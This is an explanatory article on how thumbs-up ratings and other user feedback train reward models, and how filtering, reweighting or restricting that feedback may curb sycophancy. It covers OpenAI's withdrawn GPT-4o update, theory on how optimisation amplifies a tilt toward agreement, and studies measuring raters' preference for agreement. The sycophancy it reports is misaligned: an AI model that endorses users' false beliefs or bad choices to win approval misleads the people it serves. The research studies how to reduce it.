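# Filtering, reweighting and restricting user feedback before it trains a reward model

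## What is user feedback, and how does it become a reward?

User feedback is any signal from the people who use an AI assistant about how good its responses are. Users give some of it on purpose, such as by pressing the thumbs-up button under an answer in ChatGPT, and developers infer the rest from behaviour. Companies use this feedback to compare versions of an assistant before release, and OpenAI and Meta have both described training on it. Feedback is useful because users know better than anyone what they wanted from a conversation. But people sometimes approve of a response because it agrees with them, and training on that approval can produce an assistant that agrees too readily. Filtering, reweighting and restricting feedback are attempts to remove this bias toward agreement while keeping what users know about their own needs.

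### Forms of feedback

An explicit rating is feedback that a user gives deliberately, most familiarly a thumbs up or down. Users of Meta's chatbot can also press and hold a message to attach a heart, and *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a model on those hearts. Other ratings are comparisons. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) reproduces a screen on which ChatGPT showed Lambert two answers side by side and asked him to choose one. Lambert uses this example to illustrate how noisy such data can be, because the two answers were so similar in content. Explicit ratings are also scarce. Only about one in a thousand of the Meta chatbot's messages receives a heart.

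An implicit signal is behaviour that a developer treats as feedback, such as copying an answer, continuing the conversation or coming back the next day. Implicit signals are far more common than explicit ratings because developers don't have to ask for them, but their meaning is less certain. A user who leaves may be satisfied or may have given up. Han and colleagues call a heart reaction implicit, but it is better classed as an explicit rating because the user adds it on purpose.

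Follow-up messages are the most informative signal of this sort. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, study them because asking users directly for ratings can disrupt a conversation. They sort the messages that carry feedback into praise, a rephrased request, a complaint that the answer was wrong, a complaint that also supplies the correction, and a request for something the answer left out. A developer can infer from "Could you label y-axis in this plot?" that the plot fell short, although the user only wanted a better plot.

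Estimates of how much feedback such messages contain vary widely. In *WildReward*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) had a language model classify 10,000 follow-ups from WildChat, a public log of conversations between volunteers and GPT models. The model labelled about 82% as containing no explicit feedback, 17% as negative feedback and 1% as positive feedback. Liu and colleagues read 34 conversations from the same log by hand and marked feedback in 30 of the second messages. The samples differ greatly in size, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition of feedback, because Liu and colleagues count a request for missing information as a complaint and the classifier would usually have called it neutral.

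### Users and paid annotators

Reinforcement learning from human feedback developed around paid annotators. A laboratory hires them, often through a vendor, and agrees on written instructions that cover priorities and corner cases. Lambert describes a typical smaller contract that costs about $500,000 and delivers comparisons in weekly batches over six weeks, with the early batches partly wasted while both sides work out what the laboratory wants.

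Users rate without instructions, when they like and for their own reasons, and a few rate in bad faith. Han and colleagues nonetheless argue that users' ratings reflect what an assistant's public wants more faithfully than annotators' ratings do, because annotators follow guidelines that express researchers' priorities. Lay ratings are judgements by people with no special knowledge of the subject. They include most user ratings, but also many judgements by crowdworkers on paid platforms.

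Users always rate answers to their own messages, so they are judging whether the assistant was right to endorse or question something they said. Annotators can instead rate answers to prompts that other people wrote. Lambert lists as an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, given the risk of rewarding flattery, and he traces the question to the researcher John Schulman. Existing datasets differ on this. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Chatbot Arena, a public site where real users vote between two models' answers to their own questions, with a dataset from the AI company Anthropic in which crowdworkers chose the more helpful response as if they had written the request.

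### How ratings become a score

A reward model is a model trained on feedback to score each response. Developers usually start with a language model and attach a small output layer that produces one number instead of the next word.

The standard training data are preference pairs: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which the rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of comparisons from 1952, links these labels to scores. If the reward model gives response A the score r(A) and response B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

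P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, e^(−1) is about 0.37, and 1 / 1.37 is about 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will prefer A 73% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so scores of 102 and 101 give the same prediction as 2 and 1.

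Training runs this in reverse. The developer knows which response won and adjusts the reward model so as to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

averaged over all pairs. When the preferred response is already ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31. When it is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31, and the adjustment is correspondingly larger. If many raters judged the same pair and split 73 to 27, the difference in scores would settle near 1. The score therefore records how raters divided, and nothing in the formula records why. A lead of 1 could come from accuracy, from a clearer layout or from a compliment.

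Thumbs and hearts usually attach to a single response, with no rival to compare. Han and colleagues handled this by training a yes/no classifier. They took a million responses from Meta's chatbot, each with up to ten turns of the conversation before it, and labelled a response 1 if the user had given it a heart and 0 if not. The classifier outputs a probability p that the response will receive a heart, and training minimises

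−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)],

where y is the label. Because hearts are so rare, the team oversampled them until they made up 10% of the data. This inflates the predicted probabilities, though in principle it leaves the ranking of responses alone.

This design labels a response zero if the user gives no feedback, so the many good answers that nobody marked are treated as failures. The classifier also has to model differences between conversations as well as between responses. The two responses in a preference pair share a prompt, so the prompt's contribution to the score cancels, but it remains when responses are rated individually. This matters because hearts are concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, such as companionship and personal writing, and users often give them at a friendly goodbye.

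Peng and colleagues turn users' follow-up messages into labels from 1 (the user rejects the answer) to 4 (the user is clearly satisfied). They train the model to estimate the probabilities that a label exceeds 1, 2 and 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of those probabilities. For example, probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 would give a reward of 2.6.

### How the score trains the assistant

*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published after withdrawing an overly flattering update to GPT-4o that April, describes the training procedure. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example responses. They then give it a prompt, let it write several responses, score them, and update the model so that high-scoring responses become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning a rule that assigns a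 probability to every possible response.

Left unchecked, this would drag the model toward whatever text happens to score highest, sensible or not. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

average reward − (1/β) × KL(policy ‖ base model),

where the KL divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage. The number β stands for optimisation pressure, that is, how strongly training pushes the assistant toward responses with high reward. A large β makes drifting cheap. A simpler method, best-of-N, draws N responses to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score, so that a larger N means more pressure. Han and colleagues drew four and trained on the winner. Shapira and colleagues also work out when such pressure enlarges a bias already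 present in the reward.

In practice, the reward usually combines scores from several sources. OpenAI's considerations include whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's published rules for model behaviour, and whether users like them. Each score used in training is a reward signal with its own weight. Han and colleagues used helpfulness and safety signals learned from annotators, with weights fixed at 0.7 and 0.3, and gave the heart signal a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3 in different versions of the assistant. Each reward model had its own set of prompts, so its weight determined its share of the training.

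A simpler case, a weighted sum on a single prompt, shows why the choice matters. Suppose a user asks for comments on a business plan that contains a costing error. The scores in this example are invented.

| Response | Helpfulness (weight 0.7) | Safety (weight 0.3) | User signal | Total, user weight 0.1 | Total, user weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praises the plan | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.52 | 0.70 |
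| Points out the error | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.63 |

The correction scores higher than the praise when the weight is below 0.2, and lower when it is above 0.2, even though the ratings and reward models stay the same.

### When agreement is sycophancy

Sycophancy is endorsing a user's claim, plan or self-assessment when it calls for correction, qualification or resistance. In an example from *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025), an assistant is sycophantic if it confirms a user's stated belief that 18 − 12 = 5, but confirming that 18 − 12 = 6 would be genuine agreement.

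Most conversations have no answer key. For these, Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose treating a response as sycophantic when three conditions hold: the user offers a cue, such as a belief or a view of themselves; the response moves toward it; and the move reduces accuracy, scrutiny or needed correction. Suppose a student who is upset about failing an exam calls the marking unfair. An assistant that acknowledges the disappointment is not being sycophantic, but one that declares the marking unfair without having seen the exam is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues similarly put claims of faith and value in a separate category instead of labelling them true or false.

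Other researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief, which is easier to check but leaves out most advice. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) define it as seeking human approval in unwanted ways, and their tests include asking an assistant to analyse a poem that the user has credited to the wrong poet. These differences make figures from the studies hard to compare.

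A thumbs-up doesn't record any of these distinctions. A user who believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and a user who believes it is 6 may both press the button because the response agreed with them, and both ratings enter the data as approval.

### Where a developer can act

A developer can try to correct for this at four points between the rating and the assistant. Before the reward model trains, the developer can remove examples, which is called filtering. The obvious candidates are ratings from belief-laden conversations, in which the user states or implies an opinion, conviction or view of themselves that the response may endorse or question. Filters can also use other criteria. For example, Peng and colleagues dropped every follow-up whose meaning remained unclear.

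Reweighting keeps the examples but changes how much each one counts by multiplying its loss by a number above or below 1. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest reweighting by type of claim, so that approval of agreement does not accumulate for claims that needed correction. Reweighting can also mean changing the weight of a whole reward signal, as in the business-plan example.

Another option is to correct the labels. Peng and colleagues changed about 572 labels where users had complained about a justified refusal. Checking every rating by hand would be too expensive, so calibration starts with a small set of gold labels, which are trusted judgements from a qualified expert or a check against a known answer. It uses them to estimate how user ratings err and adjusts the rest.

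Finally, a developer can limit which qualities user ratings are used to judge. Users would judge style (a response's wording and layout), while experts or automatic checks would judge substance (what it claims or recommends). This approach depends largely on whether style and substance can be separated, which is hard in a reply such as "you were right to be angry", where the same words express both warmth and a judgment.

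## How does a small preference for agreement become an agreeable assistant?

The best-known case of user ratings helping to make an assistant too agreeable is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI has named several likely causes but has not published measurements of any of them. Shapira and colleagues show theoretically why a mild preference for agreement among raters can produce a strong habit of agreeing in the assistant.

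### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI began rolling out the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company usually develops and tests many small changes to training separately, then combines them into one model. This time it combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations, and newer data. One change added a reward signal computed from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted the week after the release, describes these ratings as a regular part of training, so the new element was probably the separate signal, not the use of ratings.

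The updated model flattered people, but OpenAI was more worried that it validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, and encouraged impulsive actions.

The checks before release had given little warning. The model did well on OpenAI's standard test sets. A small number of users tried it in an A/B test, in which a company gives two versions to different groups and compares the results, and they seemed to like it. OpenAI judges these tests by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and usage patterns. The new reward signal also came from thumbs ratings, so a model that won approval by agreeing would do well in both training and the A/B test.

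Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. Several were more concerned about its tone and style, and the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. OpenAI also had no release test for it. The company released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, gave a less favorable account. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had raised concerns about the model, and the company overruled them when A/B tests showed that users kept coming back.

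By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had decided that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the model's system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before each conversation, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back first and paying users followed on 29 April, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

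In its first post, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". Three months later, in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), it reported that it had changed how it used feedback, without explaining how, and was improving its measures of long-term usefulness. The same post treats users coming back daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful, which is close to the evidence that reportedly outweighed the testers' concerns in April.

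In OpenAI's early assessment, each change "may have played a part" once staff combined them. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback likely amplified the shift. It also saw cases in which memory made sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Neither post gives the weights of the signals or compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal, so outsiders cannot tell how much the ratings contributed.

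Some of the trouble also seems to predate the update. The Star's *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (2025), a reprint of the New York Times investigation, dates one of the first signs to March, when OpenAI's leaders received a wave of emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The case is good evidence that tests of user approval can miss sycophancy, but weaker evidence that thumbs ratings caused it.

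### From a higher score to a changed habit

Shapira and colleagues first take the reward as given and ask what training does with it. They start from the objective described earlier, average reward minus a penalty for drifting. If training could solve this problem perfectly, the result would have an exact formula. For each response to a prompt,

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) / Z,

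where β is the optimisation pressure and Z is the average of e^(β × reward) over the starting model's responses. Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In this idealised form, training adds no new responses. It moves probability toward high-scoring responses that the starting model could already have given, and a larger β moves more.

The first theorem follows directly. Take any behaviour, such as agreeing with a false belief, and ask how often it occurs before and after training:

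change in rate = Cov(behaviour, e^(β × reward)) / Z.

Cov is the covariance, taken over the starting model's responses. It is positive when responses that show the behaviour tend to have larger weights e^(β × reward), and training increases the behaviour exactly when the covariance is positive. Training can therefore increase agreement even if nobody intended to reward it, as long as agreeing responses tend to score well for whatever reason.

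If every response either agrees with the user or corrects them, the theorem becomes a rule about odds:

new odds of agreement = old odds × (average weight of agreeing responses / average weight of correcting responses).

When β is small, e^(β × reward) is close to 1 + β × reward, so comparing weights reduces to comparing average rewards. Agreement then rises if agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The reward model's agreement tilt is the size of this gap on prompts where the user is wrong.

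As an invented example, suppose the starting model agrees with a certain false claim 20% of the time, so the odds of agreement are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Suppose also that the reward model scores every agreeing response 0.5 higher than every correcting one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a 0.5 lead means raters choose the agreeing response 62% of the time. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(0.5 × β).

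| Optimisation pressure (β) | Odds multiplied by | Agreement with the false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (starting model) | 1 | 20% |
| 1 | 1.65 | 29% |
| 2 | 2.72 | 40% |
| 4 | 7.39 | 65% |

In every row, the raters prefer the correction in 38 of every 100 comparisons, and only the pressure changes. At a pressure of 10, the assistant would agree 97% of the time. The reward model reflects the raters' division fairly accurately, but training favours the higher-scoring answer instead of reproducing that division, so with enough pressure the minority's view almost disappears from the assistant's behaviour.

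The effect also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed with the false claim only 1% of the time, the same tilt at a pressure of 4 would raise this to about 7% rather than 65%. Shapira and colleagues show that the change scales with the share of agreeing responses multiplied by the share of correcting ones. A model that is confident of the facts whatever the user believes gives almost no agreeing responses for training to promote.

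The example gave every agreeing response the same advantage, but real scores vary, and the highest scores count for more as pressure rises. Suppose instead, again with invented numbers, that every correction scores 1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth, an unusually charming one, scores 3. Agreeing responses now average 0.3, below the corrections' 1. At a pressure of 0.5, agreement falls from 20% to 17%. At a pressure of 2, it rises to 58% because the few charming responses have become much more probable. Shapira and colleagues construct a similar case with the roles reversed, in which rare excellent corrections reduce agreement at high pressure. The gap between average scores therefore reliably predicts the change in agreement only when pressure is weak. A developer who measured sycophancy early in training could see it falling and still end up with a more agreeable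 model.

Best-of-N selection, which keeps the highest-reward response from N draws, behaves similarly. If a fraction u of the starting model's responses score no higher than a given response, selection makes that response N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. With four draws, the highest-scoring response becomes four times as likely and a median response becomes half as likely. Agreement rises if agreeing responses are concentrated near the top. This formula is exact for best-of-N selection, whereas the formula for training assumes a perfect optimiser.

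Bhattacharjee and colleagues found evidence that a tilt also grows during real training. They trained a small Llama model with an AI judge in place of human raters, and picked 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophantic responses. For each value, they trained one model under grading instructions that emphasised it and another under instructions that prioritised its opposite. After 10 training steps, the first group agreed inappropriately 0.34 percentage points more often than the second. The gap was 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000, when the rates were 39.9% and 36.9%. With 20 values picked at random, the gaps went in both directions. The tilt came from written grading instructions, not user ratings, and even the largest gap was modest. But the steady growth fits the theory if more training steps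 mean more pressure.

The same reasoning may help explain OpenAI's remark about its primary signal. When a developer adds up several reward signals, the average gap of the total is the weighted sum of the separate gaps. As in the business-plan example, a primary signal that favours corrections can offset a user signal that favours agreement only while the user signal's weight is small enough. This fits OpenAI's account, but the company has not published how strongly either signal favours agreement or corrections.

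### How raters' choices create the tilt

The second half of the theory explains where the gap comes from. When a prompt contains a false belief, the preference pairs used to train a reward model can contain two agreeing responses, two correcting ones, or one of each. Shapira and colleagues show that only the mixed pairs can create an average gap between agreeing and correcting responses. A choice between two agreeing responses helps the model rank them against each other, but not against a correction.

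This result assumes a reward model that can give each response any score, independently of the others. A real reward model generalises from features, so it might learn from a comparison of two agreeing responses that raters like enthusiasm, and then give higher scores to enthusiastic agreement everywhere. Still, the result suggests that a developer reviewing ratings on a false claim should look first at the mixed pairs, where one response agrees with the claim and the other doesn't, because they directly show a preference for agreement.

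If the Bradley-Terry model fits the raters' choices, the gap in mean reward can be found by converting the share of raters who chose the agreeing response in each mixed pair into log-odds, then averaging across pairs. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so a 50% share gives 0, 62% gives about 0.5, and 99% gives about 4.6. The gap is positive exactly when the reward model favours agreement on average.

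So a reward model can score agreement lower on average even when raters usually prefer it, because rare but lopsided losses can outweigh many narrow wins. In another invented example, nine in ten agreeing responses are mild, and each beats a correction 60% of the time. The tenth endorses something so plainly wrong that it loses 99% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of mixed pairs. Yet the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen at any win rate for agreement below 100%.

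This should not reassure a developer much. With these numbers and a starting model that agrees 20% of the time, agreement falls only while pressure is very weak, and it has risen to about 25% at a pressure of 1. By then, training has almost eliminated the outrageous endorsements, and the mild ones, which score higher than corrections, have replaced them. An average score over all agreeing responses can hide the higher scores of those a trained assistant would use.

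Raters' choices may not fit the Bradley-Terry model, either. It gives each response a single score, so the log-odds of A beating C must equal those of A beating B plus those of B beating C. People's choices often break this rule. Shapira and colleagues show that the gap remains if the raters' tilt is large compared with the model's errors. If all the probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the model's average error on mixed pairs is 2 percentage points, a rater tilt of 0.5 guarantees a gap of at least 0.28. If the errors are too large relative to the tilt, the gap can have the opposite sign, as they show in an example with four responses.

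None of this explains why raters would favour agreement, though Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when people rate answers to their own prompts.

### The test on public reward models

To test whether real reward models have this preference for agreement, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions to which a user adds a doubtful guess or an objection. In one, the user asks whether muscle can turn into fat without exercise and adds that they think the answer is yes. In others, the user challenges the assistant's answer and asks whether it is sure.

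The experiment used 128 responses per prompt. The generating model was instructed to support the user's position in 64 of them and to put factual accuracy first in the other 64. Three public reward models, with roughly 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters and all trained on human comparisons, then scored every response. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average score. The proportion was similar across the three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. The reward models therefore favoured the accuracy-first responses on most prompts, and their tilt toward agreement depended on the prompt.

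To test whether the tilt predicted behaviour, the team divided the prompts by the sign of the gap and ran best-of-N selection on responses from a second language model. As N increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the gap favoured agreement and fell on those where it favoured correction. This is the strongest part of the evidence, because the team had measured the tilt on a different model's responses. The second model was also more sycophantic overall after reinforcement learning.

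Shapira and colleagues list several limits. Their theorems assume unlimited comparison data and a perfect optimiser, and actual training has neither. The instructions that produced agreeing and correcting responses may also have changed the responses' style, and the team did not control for length or warmth, so part of the measured gap may reflect a preference for an encouraging tone. Commercial reward models are often much larger than the three tested, and their training data are often private. The team also derived a penalty on agreement that would cancel the amplification, but did not train a model with it.

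Another problem is that some of the prompts don't involve a false belief. One example asks for the assistant's favourite colour, where the user's guess of blue can hardly be false. In one of the question templates, the user suggests the correct answer. Some of the measured tilt may therefore be a preference for warranted agreement, so the figure of 30 to 40% is best read as a rough estimate.

### How much agreement was there before?

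Shapira and colleagues' formula depends on how often the starting model agrees, and that rate may account for more of an assistant's sycophancy than the ratings do. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of open models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. The figures compare each model after supervised fine-tuning, which trains it on example responses, with the same model after training on preferences. They are percentages of responses that the tests counted as sycophantic.

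| Test | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Sides with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training raised the sycophancy score in four of the nine cases, by 4.2 points on average, and lowered it in four others. Most of the sycophancy was present before this training. The largest late increase, 11.7 points for OLMo 3 on the opinion test, came in a later stage that rewards answers a program can check, so sycophancy can increase even when the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

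Yang and colleagues also found a pattern in each model's internal activity that separates agreeing from disagreeing answers, and measured how strongly different training datasets produced it. Preference data and fine-tuning data produced it to a similar degree on average, but the models had seen between 7 and 43 times as many fine-tuning examples. In the preference data, however, the chosen responses showed the pattern more strongly than the rejected ones in all three families, as one would expect if the people or systems that made the choices slightly favoured agreement.

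These results weaken the common claim that preference training is the main source of sycophancy, but they don't contradict Shapira and colleagues, whose theory allows preference training to increase or decrease agreement. They also don't settle what happened at OpenAI, because the three models are small and their developers did not train them on the ratings of hundreds of millions of users. Yang and colleagues add that much of the fine-tuning data was written by larger commercial models, which had themselves been through preference training. Some of the sycophancy that appears to come from the fine-tuning examples may therefore have originated in that earlier preference training.

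The model's starting rate of agreement limits what a developer can achieve by cleaning user feedback. In the idealised formula, a reward that scores agreeing and correcting responses equally leaves that rate unchanged. If fine-tuning has already produced a model that sides with users 80% of the time, removing the bias toward agreement from their ratings will stop training from raising the rate further. Lowering it requires a reward that scores warranted corrections higher, or better examples during fine-tuning.

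## How strongly do raters favour agreement, and in which conversations?

Filtering and reweighting can work only if a developer knows which approval is biased. If raters favoured agreement equally in every conversation, discarding some conversations would shrink the data and leave the bias unchanged. Researchers have found a small average preference for agreement in public preference data and in experiments with paid participants, but it varies a great deal with the kind of conversation and the rater.

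### What predicts a rater's choice?

In 2023 a team at Anthropic, Sharma and colleagues, analysed 15,000 preference pairs from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, the company's public dataset of crowdworkers' choices. GPT-4 compared the two responses in each pair on 23 qualities, such as which was more truthful, more empathetic or closer to the user's beliefs, and gave each comparison a label of +1, 0 or −1. The team then fitted a statistical model that predicts the crowdworker's choice from these labels:

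P(rater prefers A) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃).

Here φ₁ is the label for one quality and α₁ is the weight that raters seem to give it. σ is the sigmoid from the Bradley-Terry model, applied to the weighted sum instead of the difference between two scores. This model correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs it had not seen, compared with roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

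Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently one of the strongest predictors of which response a rater chose, although an authoritative tone was stronger in some versions of the analysis. The effects were small. When two responses were otherwise equal, any single quality raised the chance that a rater chose the response with it from 50% to at most about 56%. Raters also favoured truthful responses, other things being equal.

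A 56% chance corresponds to a score lead of about 0.24, half the lead in the earlier invented example. A pressure of 4 would raise agreement with a false claim from the same starting rate of 20% to about 40%, so even a preference this weak could matter.

However, the measure of agreement was broad, because GPT-4 had to pick the response that agreed better with the user's "preferences, biases, and beliefs". If a user asks for a vegetarian recipe, raters should prefer a response that provides one. The effect that Sharma and colleagues found therefore mixes sycophancy with warranted agreement, and their method cannot separate the two.

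### Choosing between a flattering answer and a true one

A second experiment dealt with this by using only false beliefs. Sharma and colleagues collected 266 misconceptions, about half from existing sources and half written by GPT-4 and then checked. They sorted the misconceptions into eight levels of difficulty by asking Claude 2, Anthropic's assistant at the time, how likely each was to be true. The easiest level includes the belief that climate change is a hoax, and the hardest includes the belief that Georgia grows more peaches than any other US state. The team warns that a few of the statements may be true.

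In each test, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. The team compared a sycophantic reply with two kinds of truthful reply, a short one that only corrects the user and a longer one that also explains the mistake. The sycophantic replies were unusually persuasive because the team generated 4,096 for each misconception and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above the short correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the longer correction above the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the sycophantic reply higher 45% of the time. Much of the 95% figure therefore probably reflects a preference for full answers over curt ones. A developer who wants the reward model to favour corrections should make sure the corrections in the data are as helpful as the agreeing responses they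 are compared with.

Five crowdworkers without internet access also judged each pair of sycophantic and longer truthful replies. They usually chose the truthful one, but less reliably as the misconceptions became harder. They were not the people who held the mistaken belief, so they had no pride to protect, and they probably erred because they could not tell which reply was right. If so, some of the apparent preference for agreement is a lack of knowledge, and better-informed raters would help more than removing opinionated conversations.

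Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a reward model could do better with the same training. They made a "non-sycophantic" version of the Claude 2 reward model only by adding an exchange before each conversation, in which the user asks for truthful answers regardless of their own opinions and the assistant agrees. When they used each version to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the ordinary version consistently picked more sycophantic ones. The reward model could evidently rank truthful responses higher when the user asked for them, so its default scores understated what it had learned about truthfulness.

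Selecting responses more strongly with the ordinary reward model reduced two of the three kinds of sycophancy that the team measured: changing an answer to suit the user's guess, and repeating a user's mistake about who wrote a poem. But repeating the user's mistake became more common during the reinforcement learning that produced Claude 2, as did giving kinder feedback on arguments that the user liked. In a harder test, a model instructed to be sycophantic wrote 4,096 responses to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the ordinary reward model's top choice was still sycophantic about 75% of the time, against about 25% for an ideal scorer that always ranks truthful responses first.

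### Ratings of advice about personal conflicts

Factual misconceptions are a small part of what people discuss with assistants, and crowdworkers with no stake in the answer are unlike ordinary users. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by studying advice about conflicts with other people. They ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States.

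In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. In each dispute, the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong, but GPT-4o had sided with the poster. Each participant read either a reply that approved of the poster's behaviour or one that agreed with the forum. One experiment also varied whether the reply sounded warm or machine-like, and the other varied whether participants believed that a person or an AI had written it. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with an assistant for eight rounds.

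The table gives the estimated effect of the approving assistant compared with the disapproving one, in points on scales that run to 7.

| Participants' answers | Imagined conflict, varied style (804 people) | Imagined conflict, varied source (801 people) | Own conflict, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in its competence | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
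| Trust in its integrity | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Likelihood of using it again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants thus gave higher ratings to the responses that made them less willing to apologise or change. Tone did not significantly affect how right they felt or how willing they were to make amends. Participants were equally likely to call the approving and disapproving assistants objective or fair, so asking raters to reward objectivity might not help.

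The experiments probably overstate how much people prefer agreement to good advice. In the live chats in the preprint *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one assistant had to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified, and the other had to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Participants were in effect choosing between unconditional approval and unconditional blame. An assistant that sympathised with the user and also pointed out a mistake might have scored higher than either. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and add that people often took neutral replies as approval.

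Another weakness of the live chats is that the researchers deliberately chose ambiguous conflicts, and nobody established who was at fault. Some of the participants whom the assistant supported may have been right, in which case their high ratings were a reasonable response to good advice. The imagined disputes are better evidence on this point because a community had already judged the poster to be wrong, but participants were rating replies to someone else's story.

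Cheng and colleagues argue that training on users' satisfaction has "likely already shifted" assistants toward appeasement. Their experiments support one step of that argument, that people rate approval highly, but the team did not train a model on the ratings. They also found that 11 commercial and open models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, although other stages of training could have caused this.

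Some of the same researchers looked for the preference in existing training data. In *ELEPHANT*, Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) measure what they call social sycophancy, meaning excessive protection of a user's desired self-image. They track five behaviours, including emotional validation. According to Bhattacharjee and colleagues' summary, these behaviours were significantly more common in preferred than in rejected responses across four preference datasets, but the differences were small. Comforting a distressed user is often the right thing to do, so even these small differences overstate how much raters rewarded sycophancy.

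### An audit of three preference datasets

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, tried to separate warranted from unwarranted agreement in the data. They audited HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment. Community Alignment is a dataset for studying diverse values, in which annotators in five countries choose among four responses. The researchers sampled up to 50,000 examples from each dataset and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783. They split each four-way choice into pairs so they could compare the datasets.

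A language model, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, then graded every response. It first classified each of the user's claims as valid, partly valid, invalid, unsupported, contested, a matter of faith or values, or impossible to verify. It then scored how far the response agreed, from 0 for a strong challenge to 6 for explicit endorsement. The main measure is the win–loss margin, which is how often the preferred response was the more agreeable minus how often it was the less agreeable.

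| Dataset | Margin (points) | Preferred response more agreeable | Less agreeable | Equally agreeable | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | 35.5% | 24.9% | 39.6% | 18,060 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | 28.4% | 19.8% | 51.8% | 12,759 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | 15.8% | 14.3% | 69.8% | 32,891 |

Ties are the most common outcome in all three datasets. Without them, raters chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. The first two datasets are therefore closer than their margins suggest, because HH-RLHF has fewer ties. Two other grading models gave margins in the same direction, and Community Alignment again had the smallest.

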